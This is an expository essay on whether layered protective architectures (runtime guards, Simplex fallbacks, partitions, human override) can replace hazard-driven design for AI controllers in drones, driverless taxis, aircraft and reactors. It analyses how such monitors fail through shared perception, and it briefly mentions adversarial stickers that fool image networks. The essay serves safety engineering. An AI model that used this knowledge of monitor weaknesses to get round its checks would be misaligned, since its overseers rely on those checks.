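# How far layered architectures can replace safety-driven design in AI-controlled safety-critical systems

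## AI controllers, protective layers and safety-driven design

A safety-critical system is one whose misbehaviour can kill, injure or cause serious damage, such as a nuclear reactor, aircraft, car or hospital ventilator. Engineers now use AI controllers to run some of these systems. An AI controller is a component that has learned from data and whose outputs steer a physical process. It can do this directly, for example by setting the angle of a rudder, or by producing a plan that other software carries out, such as a car's path for the next few seconds.

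Training produces a controller whose workings nobody fully understands, so engineers often surround it with simpler parts that can catch its mistakes, such as a monitor, a backup controller, a partition that stops faults from spreading, or a person with a stop button. This is a layered architecture. In safety-driven design, engineers first work out how the whole system could do harm, then use that analysis to derive the architecture and what each part must do. The two approaches overlap in practice, but they differ on what justifies believing that a system is safe, and in particular on whether good layers could make analysis of the whole system unnecessary.

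That belief is never certain. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and calls a system safe when its risk falls below what society tolerates in that setting. The tolerated risk can be very low. At the 2022 accident rate, a person who took one commercial jet flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

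Learned components fit badly into the engineering that produced such figures. Their outputs are approximate, they become unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and they have trouble recognising such inputs. The committee compares a 5 percent error rate, which it calls excellent on the image-recognition test ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that standards require of the most critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because seven independent looks at the same pedestrian, each with a 5 percent chance of a miss, would all miss less than once in a billion times. However, successive looks by one network are far from independent. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot close the gap. Engineers have always relied on a near-complete understanding of how a system works to reach such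 levels, and learned components do not allow it.

### From fault to harm

A hazard is a system state that leads to harm under bad enough conditions. A car that follows another too closely to stop in time is in a hazardous state, even if no one gets hurt. Defects can cause hazards, and *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard terms for describing them. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that results. A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it, and many errors never affect the system's external behaviour. When a component fails, its failure is a fault in the larger system.

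A collision in San Francisco on 23 March 2023 followed every step from fault to error to failure. *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which Cruise, then an operator of driverless taxis, filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes what happened. Software that Cruise had released on 12 January had a fault in how it predicted the motion of articulated vehicles. The fault lay dormant for ten weeks. Then a city bus pulled out in front of a taxi, its rear section hid its front section, and the bus slowed down. In the taxi's local model, its current picture of the objects and conditions around it, the hidden front section was still moving forward and taking the rear with it, which was the error. The taxi braked too late, which was the failure, and ran into the back of the bus. All 300 units with that software had the same fault.

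It is tempting to conclude that safety means getting rid of faults. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects this in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Reliability, she writes, is the probability that a part meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, and a system can have either without the other. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost during its descent. Sensors on the landing legs were there to signal touchdown, whereupon the software would shut off the engines. Unfolding the legs also produced brief false signals, which was normal and expected. But nobody had written a requirement to discard them. The software engineers had also started the touchdown program early, to even out the load on the processor, as Leveson adds in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World*, so it was running when the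 legs unfolded. It shut down the engines some 40 metres above the ground. (The lander sent no data during the descent, so this is the investigators' reconstruction, though a strong one.)

The lander's legs and software both met their requirements. Avižienis and colleagues would still call this a failure, because they count a service as failing when its specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "failure". Under either definition, an engineer who checked each part against its own specification would have found nothing wrong, and more reliable legs and software would have made the crash more certain.

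### Two meanings of "layer"

The word "layer" has two meanings in this field, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion. An abstraction layer is a part of a design that others use through an interface without knowing how it works. A protective layer is a part that engineers add to stop a fault elsewhere from causing harm. A diagram of a self-driving car may show perception at the bottom, planning above it and control on top. These are abstraction layers, and stacking them does not protect anyone from a fault.

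Hiding detail makes large designs possible, but it can also hide a hazard. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives timing as an example in *Computing Needs Time* (2009). A C program defines which outputs follow from which inputs, but not how long the computation takes, so it can be correct in every line and still miss its deadline. A missed deadline is a nuisance in a spreadsheet but a hazard in a brake, and a programmer cannot find that hazard by reading the code because C has no way to express timing. Running faster is not always better, since an engine controller that fires the spark plugs too early is also wrong.

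Lee, in *Cyber Physical Systems* (2008), finds that the levels beneath the programming language also leave timing unspecified, including the processor's instruction set, the operating system and most standard networks. Aircraft manufacturers therefore buy decades' worth of one microprocessor at once, to avoid recertifying their software on new chips that would run the same instructions at different speeds. Protective layers made of software have the same problem, since a monitor can reach the right decision too late to prevent harm.

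### Guards, partitions, people and the analysis of hazards

A guard is a protective layer that checks the AI controller's actions while the system runs and can block or replace them. When it intervenes, a fallback takes over, either a simpler controller or a manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. In the scheme of *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a monitor compares the state of the machine with preset limits, a backup controller continuously computes a safe response, and decision logic selects which command to pass on. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, switches outright from a high-performance controller to a verified fallback. This approach is attractive because the guarded controller can be anything, including a neural network or a human pilot, and the guard need not model its reasoning. For it to work, the switch must happen while the machine is still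 in its safe envelope, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe. "Unsafe" must also be defined precisely enough for a machine to detect it, and Bloomfield and Rushby make well-defined safety requirements a precondition of the strategy.

A fault containment region is a part of a system whose faults cannot affect the rest. In a computer, it may be a separate processor with its own power supply, or a partition with its own memory and its own share of processor time. Ships have long used watertight compartments below the waterline in a similar way, to confine flooding to one part of the hull. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which Leveson discusses in *Engineering a Safer World*, had no dividers on its car deck, so that vehicles could drive in and out easily. When the ship left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, water flooded the deck and ran to one side, and 193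 people died. Containment regions protect only against the kinds of fault they are designed to contain. A partition prevents a crashed program from overwriting its neighbour's memory, but it does not stop a wrong steering command, which arrives through the interface meant for steering commands.

Human override lets a person stop the machine or take control of it. Flight testers use it routinely. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes an experimental controller that flies a specially equipped aircraft within a restricted range of conditions. If the aircraft leaves that range, the test system switches off and a safety pilot takes over. That pilot is trained, alert and expecting trouble. The National Academies committee warns that, outside flight tests, a human controller may lose track of the situation, miss signs of danger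 or take the wrong action. Designers also have to decide whether the human or the software has final authority. Leveson recounts the landing of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw in 1993. The aircraft's software prevented pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, a sensible precaution, but the wheels were skidding on a wet runway and the software registered the aircraft as still airborne. The pilots could not reverse the engines before the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

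Safety-driven design starts from losses, identifies the hazards that could lead to them, derives constraints on behaviour from the hazards, and assigns the constraints to the parts that must enforce them. Leveson demonstrates the steps on Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked centrifuges in Iran. The loss is damage to the centrifuges, and the hazard is that they spin too fast, so the constraint is that they must never exceed a maximum speed. A command to speed up is dangerous when they are already at that speed. One possible cause of such a command is that the controller's record of the speed is wrong, whether by accident or through sabotage, and a possible remedy is a mechanical limiter. Leveson's method for doing this analysis systematically is STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). The limiter is itself a protective layer, so safety-driven design does not exclude layers, but it ranks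 them low. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes protection systems and redundancy as among the least effective and most costly ways to design for safety, and favours removing the hazard, for instance by replacing a dangerous material. Its example is the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. This case proves that a protective layer can cause an accident, but a single case cannot establish how often that happens.

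### A drone and a taxi

The design of a protective layer depends on the task. For a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace, the guard compares the drone's position with the boundary, or geofence. Some flight permits require this check, and *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes a monitor that performs it in flight and also estimates the time until a breach. The fallback can be as crude as cutting the motors. For this fallback, *On the Design and Optimization of an Autonomous Microgravity Enabling Aerial Robot* (2016) defines a "critical volume" inside the geofence, the largest region in which a drone that loses power will still come down within the fence. A separate device cuts the power if the drone leaves this volume.

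The size of the margin can be calculated from simple physics. Without air resistance or wind, a drone that fails in level flight at height *h* and speed *v* falls for √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, and travels sideways a distance of *v* multiplied by that time. At 50 metres and 10 metres per second, the fall takes 3.2 seconds and the drone lands 32 metres further on. At twice the speed, it lands 64 metres further on. The safe envelope therefore depends on speed and height as well as position. Staying within it requires knowing the drone's position, and *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) notes that commercial drones rely heavily on satellite navigation for this. Even a drone that falls inside its fence may hit someone on the ground.

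The other machine is a driverless city taxi. It works within an operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds it is designed for. When it cannot continue, it should reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop. Staff elsewhere may provide remote assistance, which means advising the taxi without driving it. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer checks whether every path the company's learned driver proposes satisfies physical constraints and traffic laws.

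The taxi has no surveyed fence, so its guard needs learned perception to locate pedestrians and predict what they will do next. Waymo describes its checking layer as AI-based. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an underlying model that generates both the paths and signals for validating them. If the check relies on those signals, one mistake in the model could cause errors in both the path and the check. The Cruise collision illustrates this risk, because testing the planned path against the same local model would have shown a bus moving safely out of the way. Stopping is also harder for a taxi than for a drone over an empty field, since some places in a city are bad places to stop.

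### Three strengths of the claim

The strongest claim for layers is that any AI controller with a good enough guard, sound partitions and a stop button needs no system-level hazard analysis. Prominent advocates of guards do not go that far. Bloomfield and Rushby put new methods of hazard analysis first on their research agenda.

A more modest claim is that the safety argument can rely on layers for a listed set of hazards. For example, the guard on a drone might cover the drone leaving its assigned airspace but not falling on a person, which would need a separate argument. The safety argument therefore depends on which hazards are listed. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that guards for automated driving have mostly covered collisions, departures from the drivable area and infeasible manoeuvres. A guard limited to these hazards would allow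 a command that is harmless over the next few seconds but commits the vehicle to a route through a restricted area.

The weakest claim for protective layers is that they make failures less frequent. A taxi fleet with such layers might crash less often than the same fleet without them, and its operator could show this by counting crashes, without a complete account of the remaining dangers. This would be useful, but a regulator still could not tell whether the next accident will be of a kind that no layer covers.

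Different evidence bears on each claim. Engineering argument can establish what a layer needs in order to work and which hazards it cannot address. A mathematical proof could settle the claim about listed hazards, but only if the machine and its surroundings behave as the proof assumes. Probability theory relates the combined failure rate of several layers to their individual rates, given how often the layers fail for the same reason. Controlled experiments test whether guards, partitions and human supervisors perform as designers expect. Operating records are the natural source for how often failures occur, provided they are long enough for the harm in question. An accident investigation provides little evidence about rates, but a single well-documented case in which every layer worked as specified and people were still harmed would refute the strongest claim.

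## The case for surrounding an untrusted AI controller with trusted layers

### Three promises about the spread of faults

Engineers hoped to confine trouble to one part of a large system long before they built AI controllers. *The Architecture of Complexity*, by the social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), gave this hope a mathematical form. Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak compared with those inside them. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run depends on the others only in an aggregate way. His example is a building perfectly insulated from the outside, with well-insulated walls between rooms and poorly insulated partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles at its own temperature within hours, but the whole building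 takes days to even out. Once the rooms have settled, one temperature per room is enough to describe what happens next.

For faults, this means a delay before they affect other parts of the system. A heater stuck on in one room leaves the next room comfortable this afternoon but warms it by the end of the week. The delay helps if someone uses it to fix the heater. Its length depends on how well the walls insulate, so an engineer cannot create it just by drawing separate boxes on a diagram. A bad steering command travels from a planner to the wheels in a fraction of a second because nothing between them slows it down.

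In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, David Parnas (1972) proposed information hiding, the principle that each module should hide one design decision from the others. Most abstraction layers are based on this principle. Parnas compared two ways of dividing a small program that builds an alphabetical index. Changing how the program stored its lines of text affected every module when each module was a processing step, but only one when each module hid a design decision.

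Parnas expected modular design to speed up development, make changes easier and let people study a program one module at a time. None of these benefits concerns faults in a running program. He noted that his two designs could be identical after assembly into machine code. Module boundaries help programmers, but they may not exist in the machine, where they would be needed to stop a stray write to memory. Parnas later worked on run-time faults as a separate problem. *Response to undesired events in software systems* assumes that undesired events will affect even correct programs and that reliable systems therefore need special routines to handle them.

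Partitioning is meant to contain faults. Aircraft makers traditionally gave each function, such as the autopilot or the flight management system, its own computer, so a fault in one had few ways to spread to the others. This took as many as 50 processors on a large airliner. Sharing computers is cheaper, but a faulty program can then monopolize the processor or overwrite another program's memory. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) set a "Gold Standard" for preventing this, which is that a shared computer should contain faults as well as an ideal system would if every partition had its own processor and devices, and dedicated lines to the other partitions. Spatial partitioning prevents software in one partition from changing another's code or private data, or commanding its devices. Temporal partitioning prevents that software from affecting the service another partition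 gets from shared resources, including how promptly the service is provided.

The safety case for an aircraft depends on failures being independent. Certification allows a serious failure as long as it is not catastrophic by itself and other functions do not fail at the same time. A design fault in the autothrottle, which manages engine thrust, is survivable if the automatic landing system still works. If the fault can spread from one to the other, the assumption of independence no longer holds.

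However, separation can also create hazards. Thrust and pitch affect each other, but in the traditional design the autothrottle controlled thrust and the autopilot controlled pitch, with nothing above them to coordinate the two. Rushby quotes an engineer who says each constantly upset the other, especially in turbulence. The workarounds added modes and submodes that confused pilots. Investigators have attributed numerous fatal crashes to this kind of confusion, and Rushby counts the artificial division between thrust and pitch among its causes.

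Rushby (2001) points out in *Modular Certification* that a partition still lets through wrong data and the effects of a job done badly, which are the failures engineers most expect from an AI controller. Faults in physical parts can spread in other ways too. Concorde's tyres normally affected the rest of the aircraft through contact with the runway and the heat they gave off after take-off, but a disintegrating tyre could also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, a connection that no description of the normal interfaces would have included. Rushby concluded that certifying parts separately is infeasible in general, and proposed it only for software functions that share a computer.

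### Why trust goes to the guard

A partition can keep a guard running correctly next to a faulty AI controller. Bloomfield and Rushby's report, revised in June 2025, examines whether the guard can then make the whole system safe, and it contains the most developed argument for layers. The argument starts from how rare failures must be. All the aircraft of one type make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes, and regulators expect no catastrophic failure in any of them, which works out at about one failure in a billion hours. The target for driverless cars could be just as strict. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, but Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that even if Germany's annual road deaths fell from 3,200 to 320, it would still be a disaster if driverless cars caused those 320.

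Testing cannot demonstrate such rates. If engineers know only that a system has run for a given time without failing, it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A billion hours of testing would take one machine about 115,000 years and a thousand machines more than a century.

Aircraft makers avoid this because they also have evidence from examining the design. If that examination makes them 95 percent confident that the design has no faults, failure-free testing counts for about ten times as much, so 10,000 hours support a prediction of 100,000 more. This might cover the first year of service, when few aircraft are flying. Experience from that year then supports a prediction for the next. Philip Koopman, a critic of this year-by-year method, accepts it only where engineers had good grounds for confidence before they began.

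To assure a component, engineers need good, documented reasons to believe that it will behave as claimed. Learned components do not provide those reasons, because nobody can explain why a network with billions of weights will respond correctly to every input. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore try to tolerate the AI controller's faults rather than show that it has none. A guard only has to check that the controller's actions are safe in the circumstances that actually arise, not that the controller is safe in all circumstances. A much simpler program can do this, and engineers can understand that program and assure it in the traditional way. They must also assure the response to a failed check, and show that the guard and fallback do not introduce new hazards.

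The fallback controller can be less capable than the AI controller because it only has to maintain or recover safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the Simplex architecture. A taxi's fallback, for example, has to be able to stop the taxi but doesn't have to be able to take the passenger home.

The guard should also remain usable when the controller is replaced. Developers retrain AI controllers far more often than anyone can recertify a whole vehicle. If the safety argument concerns only the guard, they can replace the controller without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) calls this property separation, and reports that a common way of certifying guards violates the conditions for it. Separation could be lost, for example, if engineers measure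 how often a guard misses danger while one version of the controller is driving, because the result applies only to the guard paired with that version. A retrained controller may get into situations that the old one avoided, and the guard may be worse at judging them. An independent guard has to work whatever the controller does, even if it takes the actions most likely to cause an accident.

### Dependability and trustworthiness

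Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which seeks assurance in the AI itself through careful training, testing and internal restrictions. The perspectives differ in how much a safety argument relies on the learned part of the system, which can range from not at all to completely. Most real systems fall in between. Engineers had already developed very similar methods for using commercial software, and software of uncertain origin, inside critical systems.

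The same contrast applies to individual safety measures. An intrinsic control changes the AI controller, for example through more training on rare situations, while an extrinsic control, such as a guard or a speed limiter, acts from outside without changing it. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) liken relying on intrinsic controls to letting a fox guard the henhouse. They object that these controls improve the controller without providing a justified upper limit on how often it will still fail. The comparison is too harsh if it suggests that intrinsic controls are useless, since a controller that makes fewer mistakes needs its guard less often.

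Extrinsic controls need something outside the controller that can detect a dangerous action in time. Aircraft stall protection meets this condition. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Engineers know the critical angle from tests, a vane on the fuselage measures the current angle, and simple software can limit a command to raise the nose further, regardless of why the controller gave it.

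A guard offers less protection when software recommends doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers have trained software to recommend amounts of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure. A guard could cap the dose or reject a sudden jump. But a dose below the cap may still be wrong for a particular patient, and its effects appear over hours or days, mixed with those of the disease. The patient would already have received the dose before an outside check could show it was wrong. Safety therefore depends much more on the quality of the recommendations and on the doctor who decides whether to follow them.

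### A picture of the world and a theory of how it works

A guard for a vehicle needs to know where things are and what they will do next. The local model describes where things are. For a car, it contains the road layout, the traffic lights, and the positions and apparent intentions of other road users. To predict what will happen next, the guard also needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call a domain model, which describes how the things in the local model behave. For a car, this includes the physics of braking and tyre friction, and human reaction times.

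The domain model is usually easier to trust than the local model because people can write down and check its equations, such as those for stopping distance. But correct equations do not help if the local model is missing a pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore classify guarded systems by where the guard gets its information. The guard in an assuredly guarded system uses no AI for perception or action, while the guard in an unassuredly guarded system depends on AI, usually for perception.

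They then compare eight architectures built from two types of guard. A backup guard is conventional software with its own simple sensing and a crude response, such as emergency braking. An action guard is also conventional software, but it checks proposed actions against a local model built by learned perception.

1. The AI controller works without a guard. Nothing is assured, however well its developers have trained and tested it.
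2. The AI controller has a backup guard. The system as a whole is assured, because its safety depends only on conventional parts. This suits a vehicle inside a geofence. For a car on public roads, engineers would also have to show that such simple sensing catches enough of the hazards and that people will accept the interventions.
3. The AI controller has an action guard, and both use the same local model. Engineers can verify that the guard applies its rules correctly, but a pedestrian missing from the model is invisible to the guard too. The system is not assured.
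4. The AI controller has both an action guard and a backup guard. The system is assured, because the backup guard still works when learned perception fails. The action guard makes emergencies rarer by catching many dangerous actions earlier.
5. The AI controller and the action guard use separate perception systems of different design, and there is no backup guard. This may well be safer than sharing one system. However, neither local model is assured and nothing compares them, so the whole is not assured either.
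6. Several different perception systems build one local model together, which the AI controller and action guard share. Bloomfield and Rushby call this weakly assured, a level they associate with failure rates of around one in a thousand. Strong assurance would mean about one in a billion.
7. A backup guard joins the shared model and action guard. The backup guard makes the system assured, and the diverse perception gives some reason to believe that it will seldom have to act.
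8. Several backup guards take the place of one, each designed for a narrow set of conditions. An assured detector recognises the current conditions and selects the guard. The system is assured, and its interventions should be better timed and less abrupt.

These ratings are engineering judgements, not measurements. The preference for one shared model over two separate ones is open to question, because merging the outputs of several sensors can introduce errors, as it did before an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. A clearer pattern is that every architecture Bloomfield and Rushby rate as fully assured contains a conventional backup guard. The strong claim for the system comes from that guard alone, so it covers only the hazards the guard can detect and prevent.

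### The drone, the taxi and the reactor

A geofence can provide assurance that a drone will stay within its permitted airspace, even if its AI controller is opaque. A conventional navigation system supplies the drone's position, equations written by people predict its path, and a conventional guidance system can take control if the drone approaches the boundary. The assurance covers only the airspace boundary and depends on accurate navigation.

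A taxi whose guard uses learned perception is unassuredly guarded, even if the guard's own code is correct. Waymo's AI-based checking layer appears to be such a guard. If an operator added a backup guard that used conventional radar and emergency braking, the taxi would be assuredly guarded against the collisions that this guard can prevent, which are only a fraction of the total. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US government study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but had no effect against sideways collisions at intersections.

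They also give the counterargument that, although there may be many ways to get into an accident, only a few responses are useful in the last second, essentially braking or swerving. A guard that reliably chose between them would not need to know how the danger arose. This simplifies the response, but the guard still has to detect the other vehicle, and the intersection tests suggest that simple systems often fail to do so. Those systems met only a voluntary standard, so the tests do not show the limit of what conventional sensing can do.

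A backup guard that brakes too readily also causes problems. If its designers make it sensitive enough to catch nearly every danger, it will also brake for harmless objects, and the AI controller must then avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger it. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers must design layered systems as a whole so that the layers do not interfere with each other. This is a significant concession from advocates of guards, because it means a manufacturer cannot simply add a guard to any finished vehicle.

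Nuclear power plants compensate for a crude last layer by putting a gentler one before it. An operational control system runs the plant efficiently. If the plant drifts towards the edge of its safe range, a limitation system brings it back while it continues to produce power. If that fails and the plant crosses a safety limit, a shutdown system stops the reaction. Only the shutdown system has to meet the plant's full safety target, and its builders assure it to that level. The limitation system makes disruptive, expensive shutdowns rarer.

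Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same arrangement of layers for cars. Suppose that the AI controller detects an object ahead, classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup guard cannot distinguish a box from a rock, and would brake hard at the last moment. A safety layer between them, which uses different learned perception, also cannot identify the object, but detects it early enough to change lanes. This middle layer only has to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers and following drivers to tolerate, so no one's life has to depend on it.

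The comparison with a reactor has limits. In their companion paper, Bloomfield and Rushby describe the protection envelope of a nuclear plant as a set of constraints on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow. Instruments measure these directly, so the shutdown system does not need a detailed picture of the core. A city street has no comparable short list of constraints, and no gauge can show that a child is about to run out from behind a van. The ladder is a way to make the last layer's interventions rare, but it does not provide a last layer for hazards that only learned perception can detect.

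### Choosing controls for a particular use

The hierarchy of controls is a more general version of the ladder. The workplace safety version ranks five options from best to worst: removing the hazard, substituting something less dangerous, adding engineered barriers, setting rules and procedures for people, and giving them protective equipment. The lower ranks depend more on someone doing the right thing every time. A guard is an engineered barrier, which ranks third, one above an instruction to a safety driver to watch the road.

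McDermid, Jia and Habli, three safety engineers at the University of York, apply this tradition to AI in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They recommend using a hierarchy of controls rather than relying on any single one. They write that traditional controls are mainly architectural: redundancy, parts with diverse designs, and a few critical components built to a very high standard. Developers of general-purpose AI put more of their effort into testing and improving the model, although they also use external safeguards such as input filters.

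McDermid and colleagues also show why designers must know how a machine will be used before they can choose its layers. A humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs limits on the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch the robot's autonomy off before they approach and back on from a distance. A force limiter, essential in the care home, might do little to protect a worker whom the robot traps against a wall.

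They are also sceptical of analysing a component without knowing where it will be used. One of them advised on an electric motor that a car maker might fit at every wheel, at the rear wheels only, or in a mixed arrangement. Covering all the possibilities was harder than analysing one actual design. A company selling a universal guard for AI controllers would have the same difficulty, with many more possible uses to cover.

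### When the guard itself needs learned perception

The argument for layers is weakest where a guard has to recognise people, vehicles and intentions. A guard can check a planned path against the local model, but it has nothing equally reliable to check the local model against. Researchers have made networks misclassify images through small changes that a person can't see, and misread traffic signs that have stickers on them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, methods that guarantee resistance to such changes have worked only for fairly simple networks, not for a self-driving car's object detector. Even such a guarantee would not be enough, because a network could resist these changes and still consistently mistake a pedestrian for a shadow.

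One reply is to use several diverse perception systems, with different sensors, designs and training data, in the hope that they will not all miss the same pedestrian. There is good evidence that such combinations are more reliable than their individual members, but it is hard to say by how much in a particular case. Multiplying the failure rates would give a very low figure, but this is valid only if the systems fail independently, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to establish that at the levels required. Some scenes are hard for every system. McDermid and colleagues add that two supposedly different models are likely to have similar limitations if they learned from the same data.

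The guard's perception could also be simpler than the controller's. To plan a smooth route, the controller has to detect whether an object is a cyclist and where the cyclist is looking. A guard might only have to detect that something is there and keep the car outside a large box around it. This seems easier to get right, but Bloomfield and Rushby admit that it is hard to provide credible assurance for it. The outputs of the two perception systems will also conflict at times, and a car that stops at every conflict would be of little use.

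Bloomfield and Rushby find more promise in a system that uses its local model to predict the next sensor readings and treats a large error as a warning. If a vehicle that the car has been tracking disappears, a slower reasoning process might infer that something is hiding it, such as a white truck against a bright sky, then add the truck to the local model and move the car to another lane. Comparing predictions with sensor readings gives the car a continuous check on its perception, but the check works only if the car has detected something that later fails to match its predictions. An object it never detected may produce no large error. Bloomfield and Rushby claim only modest confidence for this design and still back it up with a conventional guard. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, go further and derive conditions under which a guard can use learned outputs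 and keep its formal guarantees.

Another reply is to narrow the conditions that each guard must handle, as in the eighth architecture. In slow traffic, forward radar with emergency braking may be good enough. On a motorway, a guard could use cameras and conventional image processing to look further ahead, and reduce speed early instead of braking hard. Bloomfield and Rushby call these narrow sets of conditions micro-ODDs, after the operational design domain. Safety then depends more on the detector that chooses between the guards, because a wrong choice would leave the car with a guard designed for other conditions. They think the detector's task may be simple enough to do without AI. That is plausible for telling a motorway from a city street, since a map would help, but less plausible for conditions that change within seconds, such as a stopped queue beyond the top of a hill.

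The most convincing reply is to change the task so that it no longer requires sophisticated perception. A driverless shuttle bus needs such perception if it shares its route with cars and pedestrians. On a separate, fenced track it does not, and a conventional guard can keep it safe much as one does for the drone. This gives up some of what made the AI controller attractive, because the shuttle can only go where its track goes. But the approach does not depend on an estimate of how often several neural networks will be wrong at the same time.

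Fencing off the track is also the reply that depends least on the guard. Planners who do this work out who could get hurt and keep most of those people out of the vehicle's path before anyone chooses a monitor or a fallback. In their companion paper, Bloomfield and Rushby rank this kind of work among the hardest and most failure-prone in safety engineering. They report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from software that failed to meet its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements, which had missed a hazard or dealt with it badly. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could lead the flight-control software to push the nose down. A guard built to the same requirements would not have dealt with that danger either.

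## The case for deriving the design from hazards

Leveson's case for safety-driven design starts from gaps in requirements like the one in the 737 MAX. She argues that safety is a property of the whole system, because it depends on how the parts affect each other and their surroundings. An accident can therefore happen even when every part meets its specification, as with the Mars Polar Lander, so protecting each part separately is not enough to prevent one.

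### Accidents in which every part works

In a component failure accident, at least one part stops doing what its designers specified, as when a brake line bursts. In a component interaction accident, the parts cause harm through the way they affect each other, which can happen even when none of them has failed. Thomas (2016), an MIT engineer who works with Leveson, links interaction accidents to complexity, which leads engineers to make mistakes in designing the whole system.

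The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an incident involving Navy aircraft that were ferrying missiles. One pilot, following a test plan, aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile. The software could substitute another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software launched a live missile instead. The pilot and the software both behaved as intended, but apparently nobody involved in the test knew about the substitution. The handbook gives no date or source for the story, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

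A 2012 crash in Moscow is more directly relevant to guards. Like the Airbus at Warsaw, a Tupolev airliner had a protective layer that prevented reverse thrust until switches registered weight on the wheels. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind and the switches did not activate. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and, with little runway left, quickly increased engine power. The extra power would have helped slow the aircraft if the reversers had deployed. Because the protective layer blocked the reversers but not the power, it made the extra power dangerous, and the engines pushed the aircraft forwards into a highway embankment.

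Accidents often combine a broken part with a bad interaction between parts. The maker of the Boeing 787's lithium-ion batteries had determined that a cell would vent about once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a protective layer for this event, a system designed to open valves and draw out the smoke. But the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so the valves could not move. Thomas points out that the software had satisfied all its requirements and that the requirements were unsafe. More reliable valves would not have helped, because they would have lost power too.

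Engineers usually analyse a complicated machine by dividing it into parts, studying each part and combining the results. This works well for weight, because the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole. According to Leveson and Thomas, it works for safety only if the parts operate independently, behave the same way alone as they do together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that engineers can examine pair by pair. They accept that older electromechanical machines came close enough to these conditions. A driverless taxi does not come close enough, because when it brakes, the driver behind reacts, and that reaction changes what the taxi should do next.

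These cases refute the idea that a system is safe whenever its parts work. They do not show how common interaction accidents are, because advocates of the theory selected them. They also do not show that analyzing the whole system would have found the problems beforehand.

### Safety as a control problem

Leveson's alternative to dividing a system into parts is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a model of how accidents happen. In this model, a system stays safe as long as its controllers, which may be software, pilots, managers or regulators, enforce constraints on its behaviour, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Component failures can cause accidents, but so can missing information, conflicting commands and outdated rules.

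Each controller acts on a process model, its current picture of whatever it controls. A pilot's process model is a mental model, and the taxi's is the local model. Feedback keeps the process model up to date, and accidents can happen when the model no longer matches reality. The Cruise taxi that ran into a bus had working brakes, but its model of the bus was wrong.

Leveson and Thomas count redundancy, barriers, interlocks and fail-safe design among the ways to enforce a constraint, along with training, maintenance and regulation. A guard is another controller in this scheme, so it can also act on incorrect information about the system or conflict with another controller.

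### Which decisions come first

Stringfellow, Leveson and Owens (2010) argue in *Safety-Driven Design for Software-Intensive Aerospace and Automotive Systems* that engineers cannot effectively add safety to a mature design. Fleming (2015) observes in *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* that older hazard analyses are most effective late in development. This encourages engineers to add safety late, when they have often already made the most important decisions and adding a guard may be the only practical change left.

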